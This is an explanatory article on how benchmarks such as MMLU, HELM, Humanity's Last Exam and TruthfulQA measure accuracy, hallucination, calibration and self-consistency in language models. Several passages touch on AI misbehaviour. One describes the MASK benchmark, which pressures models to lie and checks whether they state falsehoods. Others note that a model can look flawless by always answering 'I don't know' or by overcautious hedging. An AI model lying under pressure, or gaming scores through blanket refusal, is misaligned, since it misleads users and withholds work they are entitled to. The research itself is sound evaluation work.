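# Measuring hallucination and self-consistency in language models against general capability benchmarks

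## How language models are tested, and what hallucination and self-consistency mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing. Developers compare such models on general capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as the exam questions of MMLU or the broader suite HELM. The result is usually a single figure, the share of answers that are right. This figure does not measure how often a model hallucinates, meaning that it states something false when it has no good answer. It also does not measure self-consistency, which is whether the model gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people whose most frequent concern about AI was unreliability,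 meaning hallucinations, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them.

Researchers disagree about whether models that score higher on general capability benchmarks hallucinate less, and about whether a model's answers are more likely to be correct when they are consistent with each other. They disagree partly because "hallucination" and "self-consistency" each have several meanings.

### From a probability distribution to a score

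At each step of a reply, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters long), and a sampling procedure picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. A model therefore has many possible replies to any question, each with its own probability, and a user sees one of them. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the sampling procedure pick the most likely tokens more often.

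Repeated draws can therefore disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, under identical instructions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if the model knew it. They got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The birthday is in autumn. Turning the temperature down to zero does not remove all the variation, as NAAIMES, in its *Best Practice* (2026), points out, because the way a provider batches requests can also change the output. (NAAIMES is a network through which nine countries and the European Union work on methods for evaluating AI.)

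To score a model, evaluators fix a protocol that sets which questions to include, how to word the prompt, how to query the model and how to mark the answers. They mark multiple-choice answers by comparing them with an answer key. Free text is harder to mark because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a grader has to decide whether each reply matches the key. The grader is often another language model. NAAIMES recommends checking the model grader's marks against human marks on a sample, and running each question several times. Evaluators can then average the runs, take the most common answer, or give credit if any attempt succeeds. These methods measure different things and can give the same model different scores.

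### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" first described errors in tasks such as summarising and translating, where a checker could compare the output with a source text and see what the model had added. It now also covers errors in answering questions that come with no source text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

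A factuality hallucination is a claim that is false about the world, regardless of what text the model was given. A faithfulness hallucination is a claim that the supplied text does not support, even if the claim is true. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines the two in roughly these terms. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of a true but unfaithful answer. A document states that Google was founded in 2001, but the model, answering from the document, gives the correct year, 1998.

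Some researchers define hallucination without reference to truth. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 will say that the latest Summer Olympics were Tokyo, 2021. By late 2024 that was false, because the Paris Games had taken place, but the answer is not a hallucination under this definition because it is consistent with the training data. A description of a non-existent Hong Kong bookstore is a hallucination, because nothing in the training data supports it.

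The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Stale knowledge calls for newer information, while invention calls for abstention, or declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Checking whether a claim is invented is difficult because support for it could be anywhere in the training data. To write questions that models should be able to answer, Bang and colleagues have to assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia.

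Researchers do not use the labels for hallucination consistently. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" hallucination to mean inconsistency with the training data, while Kalai and colleagues also include contradiction of external reality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures, so a reader of a benchmark score needs to know what the answers were compared with. Most of the tests in use fit a broad working definition of hallucination as a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

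In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test models for lying, using an established definition: stating what one believes to be false, intending the listener to accept it. Because it is debatable whether a program has beliefs, they ask the model a neutral question several times and, if the answers agree, treat that answer as its belief. A second prompt then gives the model a reason to state the opposite, for instance in a press statement. A definite statement that contradicts the neutral answer counts as a lie. Honesty in this sense is separate from accuracy, since a model that repeats a mistaken belief is not lying. A grader model classifies the responses, and its results matched hand labels on 86.4% of a 150-example sample.

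Even honest errors have different causes. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish these from errors learned from bad training data, such as common misconceptions, and from systematic failures of reasoning. Checking self-consistency by repeating a question can expose confabulations, because the answers vary, but it may miss learned misconceptions, which tend to come back the same every time.

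The distinction between hallucinations and reasoning errors is unclear. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. Kalai and colleagues count this as hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt. Many people would call it a miscount, and under Farquhar and colleagues' scheme it would probably be a failure of reasoning.

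### Three senses of self-consistency

Self-consistency is agreement among a model's own answers to the same prompt, to reworded versions of a prompt, or to different but related questions. It is appealing because measuring it doesn't require an answer key.

The simplest measure of self-consistency is agreement across repeated runs. An evaluator samples the same prompt many times and calculates the share of answers that match the most common one. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses this measure. Lowering the temperature raises the share, so a score means little without the sampling settings. Wang and colleagues (2022) also used the term "self-consistency" for their method of producing a better answer by sampling several and keeping the most common, but "majority voting" is a clearer name for that method.

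Agreement across rewordings is a different property, and a model can have the first without it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, switched off random sampling and asked 13 models the same questions in several paraphrases. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but this concealed many changes on individual questions. For example, they tested the older model GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Using the majority verdict across wordings instead of the verdict on the original wording changed its accuracy by no more than half a point. The two verdicts differed on 16% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Human annotators judged 92 to 98% of the sampled paraphrases to ask exactly the same thing as the original, so a few paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Lunardi,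 Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that models gave at least two different answers across paraphrases to 15 to 30% of benchmark questions on average.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) test a method similar to rewording. They leave the question unchanged and put a harmless sentence before it. For example, they add a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They do this because the simpler checks have known weaknesses: repeated sampling can keep producing the same wrong answer, and a paraphrase can change what the question means.

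Logical consistency means that a model's answers to different questions don't contradict each other. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a general way to score it. The evaluator chooses a relation between two questions and the relation that should then hold between their answers. The pair scores 0 if that second relation holds and −1 if it fails. In the paper's example, a model that learns the statement that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. The first statement is false, since Japan has had several emperors since Meiji, but the rule still applies because it tests only whether the answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are true.

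Two models can have the same accuracy but differ widely in consistency. Suppose an evaluator asks Models A and B ten questions about a small town's history, ten times each. Model A gives the same answers in every run, six right and four wrong. It always says the town library opened in 1887, for example, when the correct year is 1878. Model B answers each question correctly in six runs and incorrectly in the other four. Both average 60% accuracy, but Model A is completely consistent, while Model B gives its most common answer only 60% of the time. Majority voting raises Model B's accuracy to 100% and leaves Model A's at 60%. If the evaluator gives credit only for questions answered correctly in all ten runs, Model A still scores 60% and Model B scores zero.

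Rabanser and colleagues use a formula for repeated runs that illustrates the same point. It gives a task with success rate p a score of (2p − 1)². On every question, Model A scores 1, even on the four it always gets wrong, and Model B scores 0.04. The formula does need an answer key, since it compares successes and failures and ignores the wording of the answers.

A model can also be consistent without being useful. Pres and colleagues warn that a model can avoid contradiction by becoming overly cautious, and Kalai and colleagues note that a model that only outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model would look perfect on tests of both self-consistency and hallucination.

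### Ten answers, marked by hand

Suppose a model faces ten factual questions, may abstain, and attaches to each answer a percentage for how likely it is to be right.

| Question | Result | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 95% |
| 2 | Right | 90% |
| 3 | Wrong | 85% |
| 4 | Right | 80% |
| 5 | Right | 70% |
| 6 | Wrong | 60% |
| 7 | Right | 55% |
| 8 | Wrong | 45% |
| 9 | Abstained | none |
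| 10 | Abstained | none |

Accuracy is correct answers divided by all questions, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. The error share is wrong answers divided by all questions, 30%, and the abstention rate is 20%. But the same three wrong answers are 37.5% of the eight questions the model attempted, and 60% of the five it did not get right. This last figure is the hallucination rate in the AA-Omniscience test, while OpenAI uses the same term for the error share.

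Ranking models by accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. Its newer model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate but made almost three times as many errors.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it marks 80% should be correct. Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. In the table, answers 1 to 4 have an average confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 75%, a gap of 12.5 points. Answers 5 to 8 have an average confidence of 57.5% and an accuracy of 50%, a gap of 7.5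 points. Because the groups are the same size, the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 10 points. With unequal groups, each gap is weighted by the size of its group. Pres and colleagues treat calibration as a kind of self-consistency, since it compares a model's description of its behaviour with how it actually behaves, but they note that this kind needs an outside source of truth.

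AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Five right and three wrong answers make 15 pairs. Answers 1 and 2 rank above all three wrong answers, answers 4 and 5 rank above two each, and answer 7 ranks above one. The right answer ranks higher in 11 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.73. The same calculation works for any score in place of stated confidence, including how often a model's repeated answers agree.

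Calibration error and AUROC can change independently. If every confidence in the table were ten points lower and the two groups stayed the same, calibration error would fall to 2.5 points, but AUROC would stay at 0.73 because the order of the answers would not change. A model that gave all eight answers a confidence of 62.5% would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its confidence would not help in deciding which answers to check.

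Researchers usually compare results across many models using rank correlation, which takes two orderings of the same models and gives 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other, and a value near 0 if they are unrelated. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between training computation and accuracy, and of −0.60 between training computation and honesty.

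## What MMLU, HELM and later general benchmarks measure and leave out

### MMLU and the value of a guess

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam designed to measure how much a language model learns from its training text across many fields. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students gathered 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test set has 14,079 questions, although *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives 14,042. The rest are used as worked examples and to adjust settings.

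Every MMLU question has four options. The evaluator shows the model up to five solved examples from the same subject, then the new question, then the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to the letters A, B, C and D, and the evaluator takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. The score is the share of answers that match the key. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because free text is hard to mark. The format gives the model no way to abstain. Even if the four probabilities are almost equal, the letter with the highest one counts as the answer, and a correct letter with 26% probability earns the same mark as one with 97%.

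Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. In 2020 the three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about the same, and the largest reached 43.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. If it knows 60%, it scores 70%, with ten points from lucky guesses, and gets 30% wrong. Solving for k gives (4s − 1)/3, where s is the score. GPT-3's 43.9% is therefore what a model would get by knowing about 25% of the answers and guessing the rest. A score of 90% corresponds to knowing 86.7%, guessing another 3.3% correctly and getting 10% wrong. If a second model knew the same 86.7% and could leave the other questions blank, it would make no errors but score 3.3 points lower.

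Models can often rule out an option or two before guessing, which raises their expected score. With two options left, a guess earns half a mark on average, while a blank earns nothing. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score unless the evaluator subtracts marks for wrong answers, as some researchers propose.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked calibration in a separate analysis. Without worked examples, GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points in some subjects. With examples, the largest gap was 14 points. GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence when asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain. The correct answer is 46, and 23 is the number of pairs. The MMLU score counts this error the same as one made with low confidence.

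### Errors in the answer key

An accuracy score also depends on the answer key being right. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each of the 57 subjects. The experts looked for unclear questions, garbled options, questions with no correct option or several, and wrong answers in the key. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample. Weighting the subjects by size lowers the estimate for the whole test to 6.49%.

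The faults are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had a fault, and about a third had a wrong answer in the key. For one virology question, the key gives sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include, and many law questions depend on US law without specifying it.

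When Gema and colleagues scored models only on the virology questions without errors, the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to first, and its accuracy rose from 57% to 93%. Other changes are harder to believe, such as GPT-4's fall from 91% to 43% on human sexuality. Dropping faulty questions could lower the score that much only if more than four fifths of the questions were faulty, so the two figures probably differ for some other reason, such as how the answers were collected. The audit is good evidence that the answer key has errors, but weaker evidence of how much those errors change model rankings.

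A wrong answer key is worse than random noise for studying hallucination, because the model scores points for choosing a falsehood. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that those models may have memorised the questions during training.

The errors matter more now that scores are high. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, note that leading models exceed 90% on MMLU. These models miss fewer than one question in ten, while about one question in fifteen is faulty, so a gap of two or three points between them may have little to do with knowledge. Differences in how the test is run can produce gaps of the same size. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), compares developers'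 reported scores with those from a uniform rerun. GPT-4 fell from 86.4% to 82.4%, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 60.1% to 56.6%. Most of the Llama models' scores changed by less than a point.

### HELM and its seven metrics

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) objected that most benchmarks put accuracy first and leave other qualities to separate datasets. HELM instead pairs 16 core scenarios with seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Each scenario combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as summarising English news articles. The scenarios include MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The team measured 98 of the 112 scenario-metric pairs and ran 30 models under the same conditions. Before that, the average model had results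 on only 17.9% of the core scenarios.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) measures calibration by sorting a model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with its accuracy. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to its own answer. HELM also scores only the tenth of answers in which the model was most confident, to test whether confidence can pick out the right ones. The paper notes that for many models it does this well, even when the probabilities are inaccurate.

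HELM measured robustness by making small changes to each question, such as typos or different capitalisation, and counting the worst result. This resembles the self-consistency tests that reword a question, but it needs an answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version is self-consistent but scores zero for robustness on that question.

None of the seven columns records abstentions or invented facts. Liang and colleagues included trustworthiness in a longer list of qualities they considered, but set it aside because judging it requires knowing the social setting in which people use a model.

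Whether more accurate models were also better calibrated depended on the benchmark. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they were, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, more accurate models had larger calibration errors, with a correlation above 0.85. Liang and colleagues found the contrast striking because both are multiple-choice tests of everyday knowledge.

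Results also depended on how the question was presented. On HellaSwag, the evaluator can show all the endings at once or score each ending separately. The accuracy of Meta's OPT model was 30.2% with the first method and 79.1% with the second. For all six models in this comparison, the more accurate method also gave the smaller calibration error, even though more accurate models tended to have larger calibration errors on the same dataset. The 2022 results therefore don't establish a general rule that more capable models are better or worse calibrated. They also come from models older than ChatGPT, few of which were trained to follow instructions.

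Robustness rose with accuracy in every scenario, though some individual models were exceptions. TNLG v2, a large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% after small changes to the questions.

Liang and colleagues also ran each evaluation three times with different worked examples in the prompt. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst run was under three percentage points. On a version of NaturalQuestions that supplies a passage with each question, the typical gap was 17 points. The GPT-3 model davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 on that version, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, so its result from a single run would have depended heavily on which examples were used.

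### What later versions of HELM kept

A year later the team released a smaller version, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), which covers only capabilities. They dropped the altered questions because robustness and fairness had tracked accuracy closely, and they cut the three runs to one to save effort. They dropped calibration because outside users could no longer see the probabilities of many newer models. HELM Lite also leaves out TruthfulQA.

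For someone interested in reliability, the reason for removing robustness is better than the reason for removing calibration. If robustness tracks accuracy, accuracy can stand in for it when ranking models, although accuracy would not have revealed TNLG v2's robustness problem. Calibration had not consistently tracked accuracy, so removing it lost information that accuracy could not replace.

The 2022 version of HELM measured calibration, but the calibration column did not return in later leaderboards. HELM Long Context and HELM Arabic, which Stanford CRFM released in late 2025, rank models by their average score across tasks. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the current description of the software, lists efficiency, bias and toxicity as examples of metrics beyond accuracy, but not calibration. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, and according to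 Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) reintroduced calibration but measured it differently. Phan and colleagues ask the model to give its confidence in each answer as a percentage, so they don't need access to its internal probabilities. The exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. About a quarter are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. A grader model compares each answer with the key.

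The launch results include both accuracy and calibration error. GPT-4o answered 2.7% correctly with a calibration error of 89%, and o3-mini, the most accurate model, answered 13.4% correctly with an error of 80%. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest error, 73%. These are root-mean-square errors, which give large gaps more weight by squaring the gap in each confidence group before averaging. When accuracy is close to zero, the error mainly measures the model's stated confidence, so GPT-4o must have stated around 90% confidence in answers that were nearly all wrong.

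The low accuracy is partly a result of how Phan and colleagues chose the questions. They tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn up to 4.8% of the total, a higher score than four of the eight models tested at launch. Phan and colleagues explain the scores above zero partly by variation between runs, since a model can fail a question on one attempt and happen to get it right on another. They also warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

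The same filter can inflate calibration error. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence would get about 200 wrong. On an exam of only those 200 questions, it would have 0% accuracy, 80% confidence and a calibration error of 80 points. This affects the models used in the filtering and any others that make the same mistakes. The launch figures therefore don't measure how overconfident the models were on ordinary questions, though the models may still have been poorly calibrated.

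HLE's answer key also contains errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If a model gives a correct answer with 95% confidence but the key is wrong, the model is marked wrong and also appears badly overconfident. The paper offers a revised set of questions and reports that the flaws had biased measurements of both accuracy and calibration.

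Phan and colleagues describe high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. In their OpenAI paper, Kalai and colleagues reply that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the maximum error if it is always right, although it then never hallucinates. The second case is decisive, but the first depends on how hallucination is defined, because an answer given with 0% confidence is hardly presented as fact. The objection also holds in less extreme cases. The model in the earlier ten-question example would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 62.5% confidence for every answer, but three of its eight answers would still be false.

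### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

By 2026, people often used the Intelligence Index as shorthand for general capability. It is a single score from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. The current version, 5.0, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the evaluations and their weights.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Weight |
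|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Completes office projects and produces files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automates work across business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers from a long document | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carries out tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carries out scientific tasks on a command line | 15% |
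| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Gives formulas, numbers or code as answers | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | Answers factual questions | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience v1.1, 1 − hallucination rate | Avoids wrong answers when it lacks the right one | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers 1,000 HLE questions | 10% |

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the same weights in a separate breakdown. Models may use tools, such as a command line, in evaluations that make up 70% of the total. The index now has almost no MMLU-style exam questions. Artificial Analysis lists MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, among its "legacy" tests, along with the full HLE. The HLE-Diamond score counts only correct answers, so the index leaves out the calibration error that Phan and colleagues reported alongside accuracy.

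Hallucination does count toward the index, with a weight of 5%, so a wrong guess can lower a model's score, unlike on MMLU. The model in the earlier ten-question example had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 60%. On AA-Omniscience, those results would add 7 points to its index, 5 for accuracy and 2 for avoiding hallucination. If it had abstained on the three questions it got wrong, the total would have been 10. If it had instead answered the two questions it skipped, and got them wrong, the total would have been 5.

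Because the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index now includes AA-Omniscience, it can no longer serve as an independent measure of capability in a study of hallucination. Artificial Analysis publishes a chart that plots the index against models' net scores on AA-Omniscience, which reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones. Suppose two models both average 50 on the other 85% of the index, but one earns 7 points from AA-Omniscience and the other earns 10, for totals of 49.5 and 52.5. On the chart, the second model looks both more capable and less prone to hallucinate, although the two differ only in how they handled questions they could not answer. A three-point difference is enough to change the order of the leading models, since the top three in version 4.0 scored 50, 49 and 48, as The Decoder reported.

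Even if the ten weighted parts in the table were unrelated and varied equally between models, this built-in link would give the index a correlation of about 0.15 with the hallucination part and 0.29 with AA-Omniscience accuracy. If hallucination rates varied twice as much as the other scores, the correlation with the hallucination part would also be close to 0.29. The weights alone could therefore explain a weak correlation in real data, but not a strong one. Subtracting the AA-Omniscience points and dividing the remainder by 0.85 removes the built-in link and gives both models in the example a score of 50.

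The Intelligence Index also changes often. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests and added AA-Omniscience. The top score fell from 73 to 50 because the new tests were harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its marking of HLE and AA-Omniscience in August, which raised scores slightly. A study that compares hallucination with the index needs to give the version so that readers can tell whether hallucination was already part of the score.

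### What a high score supports

In an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026) objects that researchers often equate benchmark results with general capabilities, although leaked questions and marking errors can distort the results. A high score on one broad set of tasks is still reasonable evidence that a model will do well on other tasks with checkable answers. Across 11 models, Stanford CRFM found a rank correlation of 0.90 between HELM Long Context, which tests work with very long texts, and the broader HELM Capabilities leaderboard. Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but not an ability to do research independently.

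A high score is much weaker evidence of what a model does when it doesn't know the answer than of what it knows. On MMLU the model has to pick a letter, and on HLE the prompt calls for an answer. Even where a model can decline, a plain accuracy score counts both "I don't know" and a confident invention as wrong.

These benchmarks also check little of what a model writes. An MMLU answer is one letter, and an HLE grader compares only the final answer with the key, so a false statement in the explanation does not lower the score. HELM included two summarisation scenarios, but Liang and colleagues did not measure calibration or robustness on them, and their accuracy metric counted words shared with a reference summary. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still contain an invented date. GDP.pdf is stricter because an answer has to satisfy every item on a marking list,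 but an unsupported claim lowers the score only if an item on the list covers it.

A benchmark can run an evaluation several times without measuring how consistent a model's answers are. Artificial Analysis runs five of its nine evaluations three or five times, but its index uses the average. Models A and B from the earlier town-history example would get the same score, even though a user could plan around Model A's fixed errors but not Model B's changing ones.

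Evaluators mark each question separately, so they miss contradictions between answers. A model can affirm a rule in one answer and break it in the next, and the score will show at most one error. In MMLU, consistency can be a disadvantage. Gema and colleagues found a formal logic question in which (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C, meaning "F and L, and not C", is marked correct but F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong. The two formulas are equivalent, so a model that recognizes this has no logical reason to choose the one marked correct.

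## The view that more capable models are also more truthful

Some researchers think the gaps in general benchmarks matter less than they seem to, because more capable models are also more truthful. On this view, most false answers come from missing knowledge or poor reasoning. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 answered that the product of 1,241 and 123 is 14,812. The correct answer is 152,643, and a more capable model would get this right. As models learn more facts and reason better, they should make up fewer answers.

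If more capable models are also more truthful, a separate truthfulness score may only measure ability under another name. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence for this possibility. It borrows the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of treating two measures as different because they have different names.

### Questions built around misconceptions

TruthfulQA began as evidence against the view. Lin and colleagues argued that a model can make false statements because it has learned its training text too well. If many web pages repeat a superstition, a model that imitates the web accurately will repeat it too. They called such answers imitative falsehoods. Larger models fit their training text more closely, so they should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but repeat more superstitions.

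To test this view, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so even "No comment" counts. It therefore also measures whether each answer is informative. A person with internet access gave answers that were true 94% of the time and both true and informative 87% of the time. For the best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the figures were 58% and 21%.

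Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
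| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The largest model did, however, give slightly more answers that were both true and informative than the smallest (last column). The smallest model was more truthful overall because 22.8% of its answers were true but uninformative, against 2.2% for the largest. Informative but false answers rose from 58.5% for the smallest model to 79.4% for the largest.

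Choosing questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong could also have made that model look worse than it was, but this filtering doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which weren't used in the filtering, showed a similar trend. On the 380 unfiltered questions, GPT-3's average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.284 for the largest, although the 6.7-billion-parameter model did worst, at 0.258. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in their questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, larger models were more truthful.

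### How the trend reversed

Newer models soon broke the pattern. An appendix to the TruthfulQA paper gives multiple-choice results for models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, in which scores rose again at the largest sizes, but only slowly. Extrapolating the trend for OpenAI's InstructGPT models gave a score of only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters, compared with 95% for people, although Lin and colleagues expected faster improvement in practice. Anthropic's models improved with size only after the company trained them to behave as if given a prompt encouraging honesty; without that training, the larger models still did worse.

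Similar reversals occurred on other tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on ten tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Average performance fell with size and then rose. The paper attributes this to distractions in the tasks that only sufficiently large models can avoid. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) is more cautious, noting that performance can also rise with size and then fall. On three of the tasks, larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones.

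Evans, Chua and Lin, two of whom helped create TruthfulQA, reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) that by January 2025 the highest scorers on the test were often the most capable models. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human performance. Scores also seemed to rise with size among base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to answer users.

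Much of the evidence for the reversal comes from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which is easier to mark than written answers. Each question has one true answer and four or five false ones, some of which paraphrase each other, so a model can do well by picking the odd one out. Evans and colleagues therefore made a version with two options per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it, which the researchers took as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This is weak evidence, because guessing alone earns 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or six.

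The two-option version also has a shortcut. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a simple classifier that never sees the question correctly labels 68.9% of the answers as true or false, using six features of their wording, such as length and number of negations. For example, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The researchers removed the pairs that contributed most to the shortcut, leaving 476 of the original 790. The rankings of 14 open models on the reduced and full sets had a rank correlation of 0.92. The shortcut therefore makes a high score weaker evidence of truthfulness, but it probably doesn't explain why some models score higher than others.

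### A single score for capability

Ren and colleagues tested whether scores on safety benchmarks in general correlate with capability. They started with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate.

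They then used principal component analysis to combine the columns. This method gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores. It chooses the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The list of weights, w, is called the first principal component, and each model's total is its capabilities score. If B is the rescaled table, the capabilities scores are Bw.

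If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The 26 chat models, which were further trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, scored between −7.56 and 4.85. This single score accounted for 71% of the variation in their benchmark results. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, the score accounted for 78%.

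The last step was to calculate the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer. The main results below come from open models of 2023 and 2024, which are far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

| Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (one of the 12 capability benchmarks) | 0.83 | 0.93 |
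| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers, truth score | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers, truth and informativeness combined | 0.73 | 0.50 |

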